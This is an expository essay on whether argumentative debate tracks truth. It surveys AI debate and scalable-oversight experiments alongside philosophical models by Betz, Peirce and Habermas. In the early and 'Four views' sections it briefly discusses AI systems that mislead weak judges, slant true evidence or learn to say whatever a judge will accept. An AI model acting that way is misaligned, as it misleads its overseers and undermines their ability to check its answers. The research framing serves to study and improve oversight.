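# Does Argumentative Debate Track Truth? Formal Models, Experiments and AI Debate

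## What debate is supposed to do, and how to tell whether it did

A debate is an exchange of arguments for and against a claim. Courts, legislatures and scientific journals all rely on some form of it. An old justification is that a false claim should fare worse than a true one once somebody has a motive to attack it. Philosophers call a procedure truth-conducive if it tends to bring beliefs or verdicts closer to the truth than they would otherwise be. Much of the difficulty in deciding whether debate is truth-conducive is finding out what people would have believed without it.

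AI has given the question practical importance. Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true, the training rewards sounding true, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor could not do or check unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ask for supervision that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance, including when a model is trying to mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that supervision must also work when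 the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a talk to AI safety researchers, gives the example of a model that proposes candidate drug molecules for a new disease. The model might draw on more information than any human could combine. But if it is sometimes wrong, and nobody knows why it chose those molecules, the list is close to useless. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes one remedy, which is to have two AI systems argue against each other and a human decide who won.

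### Three settings

The word "debate" covers three activities that differ in who is supposed to learn something.

Sometimes the participants argue in order to revise their own beliefs, and the debate succeeds if they end up nearer the truth. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025), a modelling study that draws on a framework by the philosopher Gregor Betz, formalises this kind of debate. Each debater holds a position, which assigns true or false to every sentence under debate. Three sentences allow 2³ = 8 positions, one of which is the truth, and a modeller can check whether the debaters move towards it as they exchange arguments. Programmers have built a similar procedure with language models, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and finally vote.

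Advocates in a courtroom argue opposite sides before a judge. The verdict is what matters, and the advocates need not learn anything. AI debate has the same structure, and Irving and colleagues admit that it would make for an unnatural conversation, because a debater that switches to a new line of argument concedes defeat, whereas people in a discussion learn from each other as they go. When an audience member at Bowman's talk asked why AI systems should not instead follow peer review, where authors argue for what they believe, Bowman replied that he did not want to assume a language model sincerely believes the side it picks. He thought this made the situation more like a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

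Other groups argue with the help of a mediator, who tries to bring them towards agreement. Agreement is the obvious thing to measure in this case, but it doesn't show that the group is right, because a group can agree on a mistake. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a light form of mediation. People read a debate between AI systems and then discussed it in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator who opened the session, encouraged everyone to take part and closed it after three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When panels of three copies of one language model were required to reach a consensus, the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

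### True, justified, valid

A juror who acquits an innocent defendant because he has a kind face has reached a true conclusion for a bad reason. That verdict would be scored as correct in most debate experiments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), for instance, one model solves a mathematics problem, a second criticises the solution, and the judge rules on whether the final answer is correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning. This is sensible in an experiment, where a computer can check the final answer against a key, but outside the experiment there is no key and the judge has only the reasons to rely on.

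Bowman and colleagues set their participants the goal of extracting answers in which they could be justifiably confident. Bowman later described a stricter rule. Even if one debater has plainly argued better, the judge should stay at 50–50 unless that debater has given a fully satisfactory reason to believe the answer. He accepts that many debates would then end without a verdict, as long as the verdicts reached are right. By that standard, his group's own results were only partly reassuring. After months of practice, the judges were right about 84% of the time, but they confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. A plain accuracy score doesn't distinguish these confident errors from wrong answers given at close to 50–50.

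An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true. This is a weaker property than everyday use of the word "valid" suggests. "All mammals lay eggs; whales are mammals; so whales lay eggs" is valid, though its first premise and its conclusion are false. The same argument about platypuses is also valid and has a true conclusion, though its first premise is still false.

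This limits what a debater achieves by giving a valid argument, which shows only that nobody can consistently accept its premises and reject its conclusion. In the model with three sentences, a valid argument from two of them to the third removes one of the eight positions, but never the true one. An invalid argument may rule out the truth by accident, and *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* includes an error parameter to allow for such arguments. Valid argument alone cannot establish that whales are mammals. That takes evidence from outside the argument, which is why Michael and colleagues let their debaters show the judge verbatim quotations that the software had certified, and why Bowman wants debaters to offer links to scientific papers or code that the judge can run. Even this may not be enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that a debater can frame truthful evidence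 so that the judge confirms the right proposition but still comes away with a slanted reading of it.

### Ground truth and the capability gap

Scoring a verdict requires a ground truth, meaning a right answer established independently of the debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, took the right answers from existing multiple-choice tests and cut each question down to one right and one wrong option. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles.

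Debate is meant for questions without answer keys, but researchers can measure its accuracy only on questions that have them. In their 2026 debate training, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key only to measure the results, reasoning that anyone who had such a key would simply train on it. The best-known response to this problem is "sandwiching", an experimental design by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that Bowman and colleagues developed. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is better than the participants but worse than specialists. The participants work with the model without help from the specialists, who mark the result at the end. The hope is to find methods that work the first time, with no specialist to mark the result. Bowman says it is still wide open whether judges who have practised on checkable questions will do well on harder and stranger ones.

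An experiment also needs a capability gap, meaning a difference in knowledge or skill between the debaters and the judge, because without one the judge doesn't need the debaters. Michael and colleagues created the gap by having the debaters read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted, on average at most 1.8% of the story per round. The judge lost points for each extra round, since in a debate without limit the judge would eventually see the whole story. Kenton and colleagues objected in 2024 that this handicap is artificial, because the gap between people and very capable AI systems will probably extend to mathematics, logic and much else. They instead used weaker language models as judges, and on some tasks hid nothing from them. Carro and colleagues used people with no expertise in the topics as judges, and a strong model, Claude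 Opus 4.5, as both debaters.

The difference between these gaps matters because, when a judge lacks the text, debaters can help just by quoting the right passage. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suspect that some published gains came from this, and that debate did less to help judges check an argument they could already see.

### Better than what?

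Whether a debate helped its judges depends on how accurate they would have been without it. Suppose that judges choose the right one of two answers 70% of the time after hearing a debate. If they would have scored 55% unaided, the debate raised their accuracy by 15 percentage points. If they would have scored 75% unaided, it lowered their accuracy by 5 points, even though 70% is still better than the 50% they would get by guessing.

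Real results can be very close to these figures. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people hard two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning a language model, which was right 75% of the time by itself. Each participant talked with only one AI system, although half first read its arguments for both answers. The conversation helped people a good deal, but they would have done better by copying the model's answer.

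Copying a model's answers is a hard baseline to beat, but it isn't oversight, because someone who accepts everything from a model that is right 75% of the time scores 75% and catches none of its errors. In the same experiment, people who had read arguments for both answers did no better overall, but they were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. That comparison was exploratory and should be treated with some caution, but it suggests looking separately at the questions the model got right and those it got wrong. Elasky and colleagues give equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers when they score their judges.

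The judge's unaided accuracy matters most as a baseline when it is far from 50%. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the stories were fictional and judges began almost all debates close to 50–50, so their unaided judgement was about as accurate as guessing. Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited about half of their judges from people with a false general belief about the topic. The judges who went on to read a debate started at 41.3% accuracy, below chance, and finished at 57.6%. That is a large gain of 16.3 points over their starting accuracy, though only 7.6 points above chance. The starting point is the better comparison because the purpose was to see whether debate corrects people.

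Debate can also be compared with advice from a single source. In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, one adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a similar position, which makes consultancy a natural baseline for debate. Judges in the 2023 experiment were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues recorded judgements both before and after, and their results show most clearly why several baselines are useful. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Accuracy after consultancy was therefore ten points better than guessing but slightly worse than with no advice.

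Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead when the groups start at different levels of accuracy. Carro and colleagues report a gain of 16 points from debate and a loss of 2.5 from consultancy, but their consultancy group started at 51.3%, ten points above the debate group. The debate group finished only 9 points ahead, so about half of debate's apparent 18.5-point advantage comes from the difference in starting accuracy.

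Consultancy is also a weak baseline. The experimenters make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser scores only 50%. They did this to imitate the worst that RLHF might produce, but ordinary chatbots are right more often than that. Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that consultancy was probably easy to beat. A clear win over judges answering directly would have impressed them more, and they found one where the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, but results elsewhere were mixed. A fairer comparison is "open consultancy", in which the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. Elasky and colleagues used it on programming and logic problems, and adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models.

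Groups that discuss and then vote should be compared with groups that vote without discussing. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made this comparison using five copies of a small model on seven tests. One copy alone averaged 72.1%. Five copies reached 76.9% when they voted straight away, but only 73.8% when they discussed for two rounds first.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, doubt that experiments of this kind generalise to other oversight methods. They propose measuring how far a procedure favours an AI system that tells the truth over one that deceives. This measure is closer to what a developer needs to know if the verdicts are used as rewards in training.

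### Four views

On the most hopeful view, exchanging arguments removes error, because every valid argument shows that some combination of beliefs is inconsistent, and people who keep revising their beliefs should drift towards the truth. Others treat the agreement that inquirers would reach under ideal conditions of discussion as the standard of truth, which leaves no further ground truth for scoring a debate. The AI safety proposal is the narrower claim that a weak judge can settle a debate between two much stronger systems, provided that each has the ability and the incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Pessimists answer that exchanging arguments makes opinions diverge, because people adopt the arguments that suit what they already believe.

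Optimists and pessimists about debate disagree on four points. The first is whether a debater can hide a false step in an argument so long that nobody can find it. If so, a weak judge can't rely on the debate, even when the opponent is honest. The second is whether a debater can mislead by choosing among true arguments, in which case checking each argument for validity won't protect the judge. The third is whether debate can overcome judges' prior beliefs and limited understanding, which are the pessimists' main evidence, or only gives judges more material to misinterpret. The fourth is whether rewarding debaters for winning teaches them to tell the truth or to say whatever the judge will fall for.

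## The view that exchanging arguments removes error

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of open argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that anyone who silences an opinion may be silencing a truth, and can rule that out only by assuming that they cannot be wrong. The opinion may also be partly true and supply something the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it forget why they believe the opposite. Mill did not think people reason especially well, but he hoped they could correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. He thought discussion was necessary because facts need interpreting.

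Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, put criticism at the centre of scientific method. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes the claim. So scientists should propose bold theories and let their colleagues try to refute them. On this account, a physicist may be strongly attached to her theory, provided that her rivals are free to attack it. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* compares this to debate, where arguments also refute claims but do not prove them.

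But criticism may also lead people to replace one false belief with another, or to give up a true one. Explaining when criticism leads people to the truth, and how much criticism they need, requires a more exact account.

### Betz's model

In *Debate Dynamics*, Betz (2013) used computer simulations to test whether argument brings opponents closer to each other and to the truth. The simulated debaters hold positions on a fixed pool of sentences and draw the premises and conclusions of their arguments from the same pool. Once they accept an argument, no debater may hold a position that makes its premises true and its conclusion false. A debater who held such a position moves to the permitted position that requires her to change her mind about the fewest sentences. Her accuracy is the share of sentences she gets right.

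Suppose that of three sentences, p and q are true and r is false. A debater accepts p and r but rejects q, so she is right only about p. Someone then argues "p, therefore q". This rules out two of the eight possible positions, the ones that accept p and reject q, and hers is one of them. Two of the remaining six differ from hers by a single change. She can accept q, which makes her right about two sentences, or give up p, which makes her right about none. If she chooses between them at random, her expected accuracy stays at one in three. The inference is good and doesn't rule out the true position, but it gives her no basis for choosing between the two changes.

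Here is how the debate might continue if she makes the unlucky choice.

| Argument accepted | Positions left | Her beliefs about p, q, r | Right beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | true, false, true | 1 |
| p, therefore q | 6 | false, false, true | 0 |
| Not p, therefore q | 4 | false, true, true | 1 |
| q, therefore not r | 2 | false, true, false | 2 |
| q, therefore p | 1 | true, true, false | 3 |

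She eventually reaches the truth, but she changes her mind four times to correct two mistakes. If she had accepted q at the start, she would have reached the truth one argument sooner, with two changes. An observer who stopped the debate after the first argument would conclude that it had made her beliefs less accurate, even though she has corrected both mistakes after the fourth.

### How much argument it takes

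Betz tracks the progress of a debate by its inferential density, which measures how much the arguments have narrowed the choice of positions. With n sentences and s surviving positions, the density is (n − log₂ s)/n. It starts at 0, when every position is available, and reaches 1 when a single position is left. In the example it is 0.14 after the first argument and 0.33 after the second.

To study agreement, Betz generated half of the starting positions at random and gave each a partner by changing a random number of its truth values, so pairs of debaters began anywhere from near-total agreement to near-total opposition. When arguments arrived at random, average agreement in what he calls compact debates fell slowly until the density was about 0.6, then began to rise (*The Consensual Dynamics of Simple Random Debates*, Betz, 2013). Agreement rose slightly faster in fragmented debates, where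 the surviving positions lie on separate islands. Debaters on the same island come together as it shrinks. Even allowing for a difference at the start, compact debates didn't catch up before a density of 0.9.

Very few positions remain at these densities. Twenty sentences allow 1,048,576 positions, of which 256 are left at a density of 0.6 and four at 0.9. So if a compact debate over twenty sentences follows this pattern, argument has to eliminate more than 99.9% of the positions before it starts to bring people together. Few real debates can be near that point. Kopecky (2025), in *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*, even found that rational debaters in such a model can polarise.

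The second half of Betz's book is about truth, and its subtitle gives his general answer, *How Controversy Improves Our Beliefs*. The three-sentence example shows why the improvement can be slow. Before any argument, the average position gets 1.5 of the three sentences right. The argument "p, therefore q" removes two positions, one with a single right belief and one with two, so the average of the remaining six is still 1.5. If someone then argues "p and q, therefore not r", also a good inference, this removes only one position, which had two right beliefs, and the average drops to 1.4. The early arguments in a debate can easily remove positions that were close to the truth and leave worse ones in place.

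### Who argues, and from what

Betz compared four strategies for choosing arguments. Two start from premises the debater accepts: she fortifies when she argues for a conclusion she accepts, and attacks when she argues for one her opponent rejects. The other two start from premises her opponent accepts: she converts when she argues for a conclusion she accepts, and undercuts when she argues for one her opponent rejects.

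An argument forces someone to revise their position only if they accept all its premises and reject its conclusion. Undercutting always forces the opponent to revise. Converting does so whenever the two debaters disagree about the conclusion, and fortifying and attacking do so only if the opponent shares the speaker's premises. This matters for truth because a debater who never has to revise a position never corrects an error. In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, which uses a larger set of strategies, pairs tended to end up most accurate when at least one debater kept forcing someone to revise.

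Betz also varied the debaters' background knowledge. Suppose that in the worked example everyone already knows that p is true. This rules out half of the eight positions before the debate starts. The argument "p, therefore q" then removes half of the remaining four, whereas without the background knowledge it removed only a quarter of the eight. The debater can no longer escape the argument by giving up p, so she has to accept q, and she goes from one right belief to two. Shared knowledge of p has turned an argument that was as likely to hurt as to help into one that can only help. I would also expect real debates to be more productive when the participants share a true belief that they will not give up.

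How strongly agreement suggests truth also depends on how much argument came before it. Suppose two debaters are equally likely to end up at any position that argument has not ruled out. If they agree while six positions remain, the chance that they have agreed on the truth is one in six, the same as the chance that either alone is right. An outsider who does not know how many positions remain may still learn something from their agreement, because two people who started far apart would rarely reach the same position unless few were left. This reasoning fails if they agreed from the start or copied each other.

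### What the guarantee rests on

If every accepted inference holds at the true position, that position always survives. If the arguments also remove every other position, anyone who keeps to a surviving position must end up at the truth, but both conditions are hard to meet.

A position may be wrong about only one sentence, r. An argument that rules out this position but not the truth can rule out only positions that are wrong about r, so it doesn't rule out the position that is wrong only about q. Each position with a single error therefore needs its own argument, and a debate over twenty sentences needs at least twenty arguments to remove all error. If one-premise arguments are drawn at random from those that don't rule out the truth, it takes roughly a hundred.

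A longer debate gives the debaters more chances to make an error. If they accept one inference that fails at the true position, they rule that position out permanently, because the model has no way to reinstate it. With a 1% chance of such an error at each step, the true position remains after a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, too, less argumentative strategies did better in long debates when debaters could make errors.

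Logic alone also cannot supply all the good inferences. If "p, therefore q" and "not p, therefore q" were both logically valid, q would be a logical truth. So when q is an ordinary fact, at least one of the two inferences must depend on unstated knowledge of the world. The simulated debaters can reach the whole truth by argument because the modeller allows only inferences that are consistent with that truth.

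### Arguments as evidence

Bayesian models treat belief as a matter of degree. *Argumentation and belief updating in social networks* (Masterton and Olsson, 2013) applies this approach to argument among connected people. The basic rule is that a listener multiplies her odds for a claim by the probability of meeting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of meeting it if the claim is false.

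Mistakes do less damage under this rule, as the three sentences show. Suppose a listener starts with equal confidence in all eight positions and thinks an inference is nine times as likely to look convincing where it holds as where it fails. She then hears the bad argument "p, therefore r" and finds it convincing. Betz's rule would have her discard the true position permanently, but as a Bayesian she lowers its probability from 12.5% to 1.8%, and later arguments can raise it again. Each good argument that distinguishes the truth from a given rival multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by nine, and each bad one divides them by nine. The odds therefore rise overall as long as the good arguments outnumber the bad.

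The drawback is that no single good argument is conclusive. The listener must also judge correctly how reliable the arguments are, and must not count one argument three times because she heard it from three friends. Textbook Bayesianism has trouble with debate for another reason: it assumes that people already know all the logical consequences of their beliefs, so a valid argument could never teach them anything. Betz's debaters, by contrast, discover these consequences one argument at a time.

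### Adding evidence to the model

Betz's degree of justification combines the two approaches. To calculate it for a hypothesis, he takes the surviving positions that are compatible with the evidence and finds the share on which the hypothesis is true. Before any argument, p and q each have a degree of one half. The argument "p, therefore q" raises the degree of q to two thirds but lowers that of p to one third, although p is true. Once the debaters also have evidence that p is true, the degrees of both p and q rise to 1.

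Betz (2015) found that how reliably a high degree of justification indicates truth depends on the density of the debate and the amount of evidence. He assumed that all the evidence was true. Günth-Stiegeler (2023), in *Reasoning with False Evidence*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed 1,000 of Betz's simulated debates. The degree of justification became a less reliable indicator as the share of false evidence grew. With enough false evidence, collecting more evidence no longer improved its reliability, however dense the debate. When too little of the evidence was true, the degree of justification was unreliable, and so were two other measures based on how much the evidence raises a hypothesis's probability. More argument and more evidence therefore can't be relied on to correct for bad evidence, which seriously qualifies Mill's hope.

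Günth-Stiegeler also reconstructed a real debate, the Devonian controversy of the 1830s, in which British geologists disputed the age of the older rocks of Devon. Some dated rocks by their minerals and others by their fossils, and neither method gave a result without further assumptions. The geologists often changed what they accepted as evidence, and agreed on a dating criterion only at the end. The main participants did reach a consensus on the date, and geologists still use the Devonian period that came out of the dispute. Yet no two of them ever accepted exactly the same body of evidence. The case is encouraging for Mill and Popper, but the geologists revised their evidence along with their conclusions, which the simple elimination model does not allow.

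### False premises, effort and judges

In Betz's model, an argument that is consistent with the truth can still mislead someone. Suppose a debater believes all three sentences and is wrong only about r. She hears "r, therefore not q", which doesn't rule out the true position because r is false. She can give up r, which takes her to the truth, or give up q, which leaves her with one correct belief. If she is sure of r, she will give up q. The basic model treats the two moves as equally good and has no rule that she check the premise first.

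Simulated debaters also find arguments, recognise good inferences and locate the nearest surviving position without effort. Günth-Stiegeler notes that for every debate she studied, calculating a hypothesis's degree of justification was far beyond human ability. Her computers could do it, but a jury or committee has to rely on a rougher method, and may not notice that an argument has ruled out a position the group still holds.

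Unlike AI debate, the model also has no judge to decide who won. The judge in AI debate needs the answer to only one question, so the arguments have to remove only the positions that answer it wrongly. But the judge must recognise the good inferences and reject the bad ones while knowing far less than the debaters and hearing only the few arguments they chose to present.

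## The view that ideal agreement is the standard of truth

In Betz's simulations, the modeller decides which sentences are true before anyone starts to argue. Some philosophers have instead explained truth as what people would agree on if they inquired or argued well enough. If they are right, the outcome of an ideal debate is true by definition.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave an early version of this view in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). He proposed to clarify a concept by asking what effects we expect from the things it applies to. To call something hard, for example, is to expect that few other substances will scratch it. He then applied this test to truth and reality. Scientists who measure the speed of light by different methods get different results at first, but the results converge as the methods improve. Peirce defined truth as the opinion on which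 everyone who investigates is fated to agree in the end. He allowed that human stubbornness might delay this agreement indefinitely, or even lead the whole species to accept an arbitrary claim. That would not make the claim true, because inquiry taken far enough would still lead people away from it.

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher, based his account on discussion. In an essay of 1973 he held that a claim is true if everyone who could join the discussion would agree to it in an "ideal speech situation", which has four conditions:

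- Everyone has an equal chance to start a discussion and to keep it going.
- Everyone has an equal chance to offer claims, interpretations and justifications and to challenge other people's, so that no assumption is exempt from criticism.
- Everyone has an equal chance to express their attitudes, feelings and intentions, so that participants are open with themselves and each other.
- Everyone has an equal chance to give orders and to refuse them, so that nobody argues from a position of power.

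Habermas thought that under these conditions only the "forceless force of the better argument" can change anyone's mind. The teaching slides *Habermas' consensus theory of truth* summarise his theory as the claim that a sentence is true if and only if it can be upheld in rational discourse. Habermas saw something like this ideal in the salons of eighteenth-century Europe, where people discussed matters of common concern as equals, though even the salons probably never fully realised it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas*.

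### Three claims about agreement

People who connect truth with agreement may be making any of three claims. Suppose engineers are debating whether a bridge can carry a certain load. The definitional claim is that "the bridge will hold" is true because the engineers would agree on it under ideal conditions. The evidential claim is that the steel determines whether the bridge will hold, but agreement among well-informed engineers is a good reason to believe that it will. The procedural claim is that the engineers should follow rules of discussion that aim at agreement, perhaps because such rules are fair or reveal mistakes.

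Someone can accept that consensus is evidence of truth and deny that ideal agreement defines truth, as Betz does. Even if ideal agreement did define truth, the agreement of actual engineers might still be poor evidence of what ideal engineers would say.

### Objections to the definition

If a drug or a threat made everyone accept a claim, that would not make it true, so the agreement has to rest on good reasons. But it is hard to explain what makes a reason good without relying on truth. The definition of a valid argument, for instance, already refers to truth. It would be circular to use that definition and then define truth as what valid arguments would lead people to agree on.

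Habermas can reply that his four conditions specify only what each participant may do, without mentioning truth, and that a good reason is whatever persuades people who discuss under those conditions. This avoids the circle, but it leaves unclear why the outcome should be true. Equal and honest participants might all lack the same evidence or make the same mistake. The philosopher Donald Davidson posed a dilemma for accounts of this kind. If humans could meet the ideal conditions, the participants can still be wrong. If the conditions rule out error altogether, the account loses the connection with human abilities that made it attractive.

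Cheryl Misak, a defender of Peirce, replies that he was describing what people commit themselves to when they assert something, not offering a definition. They commit themselves to the claim surviving any amount of further inquiry. Circularity is harmless in such a description. But anyone who accepts this reply gives up the idea that agreement makes a claim true.

A different objection concerns truths that nobody could discover. Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon. No trace of the number survives, so even ideal participants would have no reason to agree on either answer. The definition then implies that neither answer is true, although one of them must be.

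Peirce thought it unreasonable to assume that any meaningful question would stay unanswered however far inquiry went. In 1878 he also accepted the strange consequence that there is no difference between a hard thing and a soft thing until somebody tests them. He imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it, and asked whether it would be false to call it soft. He later changed his mind and held that the diamond was hard because it would have resisted scratching. By the same reasoning, the number of Caesar's hairs was even if someone who had counted them would have found it even. But then the answer depends on Caesar's hair, and counting is only a way to find it out.

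Unlimited evidence would not solve the whole problem. The sentence "The number was even, and nobody ever believes that it was" may well be true. But if inquirers agreed on it, they would believe the first half, which would make the second half false. This argument adapts a proof that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963. A defender of the definition can exempt sentences about what people believe, but then the definition no longer covers every truth.

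More generally, ideal conditions may change the fact under discussion. Philosophers call overlooking this possibility the conditional fallacy. "Nobody has ever held an ideal discussion" is presumably true, but people who were holding one would agree that it was false. Similarly, workers in a factory may be too frightened to report accidents. In an ideal speech situation they would not be frightened, and they would rightly agree that they were free to speak.

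The usual reply is that the ideal participants should judge our situation instead of their own. They would ask whether the workers in the actual factory are frightened, and they would answer correctly if they had accurate information about it. But facts about the factory must be what make that information accurate. If its accuracy depended on a further ideal agreement, the same problem would arise for that agreement.

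### Habermas changes his mind

Habermas eventually accepted much of this criticism. In *Truth and Justification*, published in German in 1999, he gave up the consensus account for empirical claims and held that they concern a world that exists independently of what anyone says about it. A new argument can leave a claim unjustified, but it cannot make a true claim false. A claim that proves false was false all along, however good the discussion that supported it. People still need discussion when a belief fails in practice, because they have to decide what to believe instead.

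He kept the account for moral rightness. *Kantian Pragmatism and Truth* (2020) stresses that his consensus theory was never only about truth. In his view, there is no independent moral world for a norm to match, and a norm is right if everyone it affects would accept it in an ideal discussion. Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that do not depend on anyone's agreement, reject this half of the theory too.

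The conditional fallacy also remains a problem for this view. Whether a frightened worker ought to report an accident depends partly on the danger she is in. Participants in an ideal discussion face no such danger, so they would have to judge the norm as it applies to people in her position. Even on Habermas's theory, only ideal agreement makes a norm right, so agreement within an actual group, such as one using the AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, is not enough.

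### Rules that aim at agreement

Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in Amsterdam, contains a detailed version of the procedural claim. They treat argument as a way to resolve differences of opinion. Under their rules, anyone who puts forward a view must defend it if asked, using only premises and kinds of inference that the other side accepts.

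Botting argued in *A Pragma-Dialectical Default on the Question of Truth* (2010) that people who follow these rules will generally also reach sound beliefs. Some of the theory's supporters claim less. Bart Garssen and Jan Albert van Laar wrote in the same year that the theory only tests views against the starting points that participants happen to choose. Harvey Siegel and John Biro, in *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma* (2010), took this as an admission that a conclusion can be reasonable by the rules and still be unreasonable to believe.

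The standard test case is a group of gamblers who all believe that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. They follow every rule, argue from this belief and agree that the next toss will probably be tails. Their reasoning is bad, even though nobody in the group objects to it.

Botting grants this, but he wants to judge the procedure over many discussions, just as we count eyesight as a reliable source of beliefs even though it sometimes deceives us. The gamblers carry their commitments from one discussion to the next, and they believe what they see. When their predictions keep failing, their commitments become inconsistent and they have to give one up. Botting concludes that we may presume an agreement to be true until someone produces evidence against it.

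Lumer (2012), in *The Epistemic Inferiority of Pragma-Dialectics*, doubts that the gamblers would notice their mistake. Most gamblers only think tails is more likely, so one more head doesn't refute them. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose they think tails has a 60% chance after five heads. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 200 such occasions to tell 60% from 50%. Only one toss in 32 follows five heads, so they would have to record more than 6,000 tosses.

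They would also have to agree that the record matters. Botting borrows an argument from the philosopher Felix Kaufmann, who thought that science can defeat magic because both sides accept that predictions should come true. Lumer doubts that believers in magic ever accepted such a rule. He adds that religious believers have explained failed predictions as trials or punishments from God.

Lumer also asks what Botting is claiming. People who agree without using sound methods will be right only by luck. If the rules merely leave people free to use sound methods, perhaps slightly more than half of their agreements will be true, though Lumer declines to guess. That result would be due to the methods rather than the rules. He also objects that an informed person may have to withdraw a justified claim because the others do not share her premises. Botting concedes that the rule is too strict here,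 which matters for any debate in which one side knows much more than the other.

Lumer is more convincing about the gamblers. They correct themselves only if they let observation overrule an inference they all accept, and the aim of reaching agreement does not require them to do so. Groups may also differ in how they assess evidence, and De Langhe (2013) simulated this and found that it lowers the value of consensus as evidence. In the wider dispute, Garssen (2023) rejected the charge that pragma-dialectics neglects questions of knowledge in *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines*, and Siegel (2024) replied in *Arguing About Arguing With Arguments*.

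### What lasting disagreement shows

If inquiry into a fact leads to agreement, lasting disagreement might show that there is no fact, or that it has no influence on what people believe. Philosophers have long argued against moral facts in this way. *A computer simulation of the argument from disagreement* (Gustafsson and Peterson, 2010) tested the argument with a model.

Each of 50 simulated people has an opinion between 0 and 1 about how praiseworthy a practice such as abortion is. In every round, each person moves slightly towards the average of the opinions within 0.1 of her own. This part of the model comes from Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, who had shown that people who listen only to those with similar opinions can settle into separate camps. Gustafsson and Peterson added temporary authorities and sudden political shifts, and they replaced each person after 30 to 70 rounds with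 a successor who had a somewhat different view.

When Gustafsson and Peterson ran their model without a moral fact, disagreement lasted through all 1,000 rounds. They then added a moral fact that influenced everyone a third as strongly as a single authority did, and the group reached consensus within a moderate number of rounds, even with 50 authorities instead of five. They concluded that moral facts about abortion either do not exist or have no significant effect on people's opinions.

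Such a weak pull is enough because the fact pulls the same way in every round, whereas authorities come and go and pull in different directions. A person's previous opinion has a weight of 200, and the average of her neighbours' opinions and the moral fact each have a weight of 1. If she and her neighbours agree, and nothing else affects them, each round takes them 1/202 of the remaining way to the fact. They cover half the original distance in about 140 rounds and more than 99% of it in 1,000.

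How many years this takes depends on how often people reconsider their opinions. If they reconsider once a month, they cover half the distance in about 12 years. If they reconsider once a year, which is Gustafsson and Peterson's cautious assumption, it takes 140 years. A century of disagreement about abortion would then be unsurprising even if a moral fact were influencing everyone.

Gustafsson and Peterson ran the simulation 10,000 times, raising or lowering the settings by up to half, and report that the outcome stayed much the same. In one exception, with seven permanent authorities of limited influence, disagreement persisted despite the moral fact, although after a few hundred rounds hardly anyone held certain views. They also accept that lasting disagreement does not prove there is no truth to find. People disagree about whether there is life in other galaxies, for example, but there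 may be a true answer that has not yet affected their opinions.

Vallinder and Olsson (2013), in *Do computer simulations support the Argument from Disagreement?*, got a different result using Laputa, a program that simulates people inquiring into a single claim and exchanging arguments about it. The simulated people update their degrees of belief by Bayes's rule and also keep revising how much they trust each source. When their own inquiries were no better than guessing, the average society split 50–50. When the inquiries were right 75% of the time, most people came to believe the truth, but a substantial minority came to believe the opposite.

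Vallinder and Olsson suggest that most deep moral disputes look more like this second result, with opinion split roughly 70–30, and are therefore consistent with the existence of moral facts. Their evidence is weak. They point out that most nations have rejected capital punishment, but that doesn't show how individuals are split.

They also argue that in Laputa even a 50–50 split is compatible with moral facts, because reliable inquirers who distrust one another can end up on opposite sides. In one of their examples, two people each expect the other's arguments to favour the right side only 38% of the time. Both argue for the claim when they are at least 58% confident in it, and against it when they are at most 42% confident.

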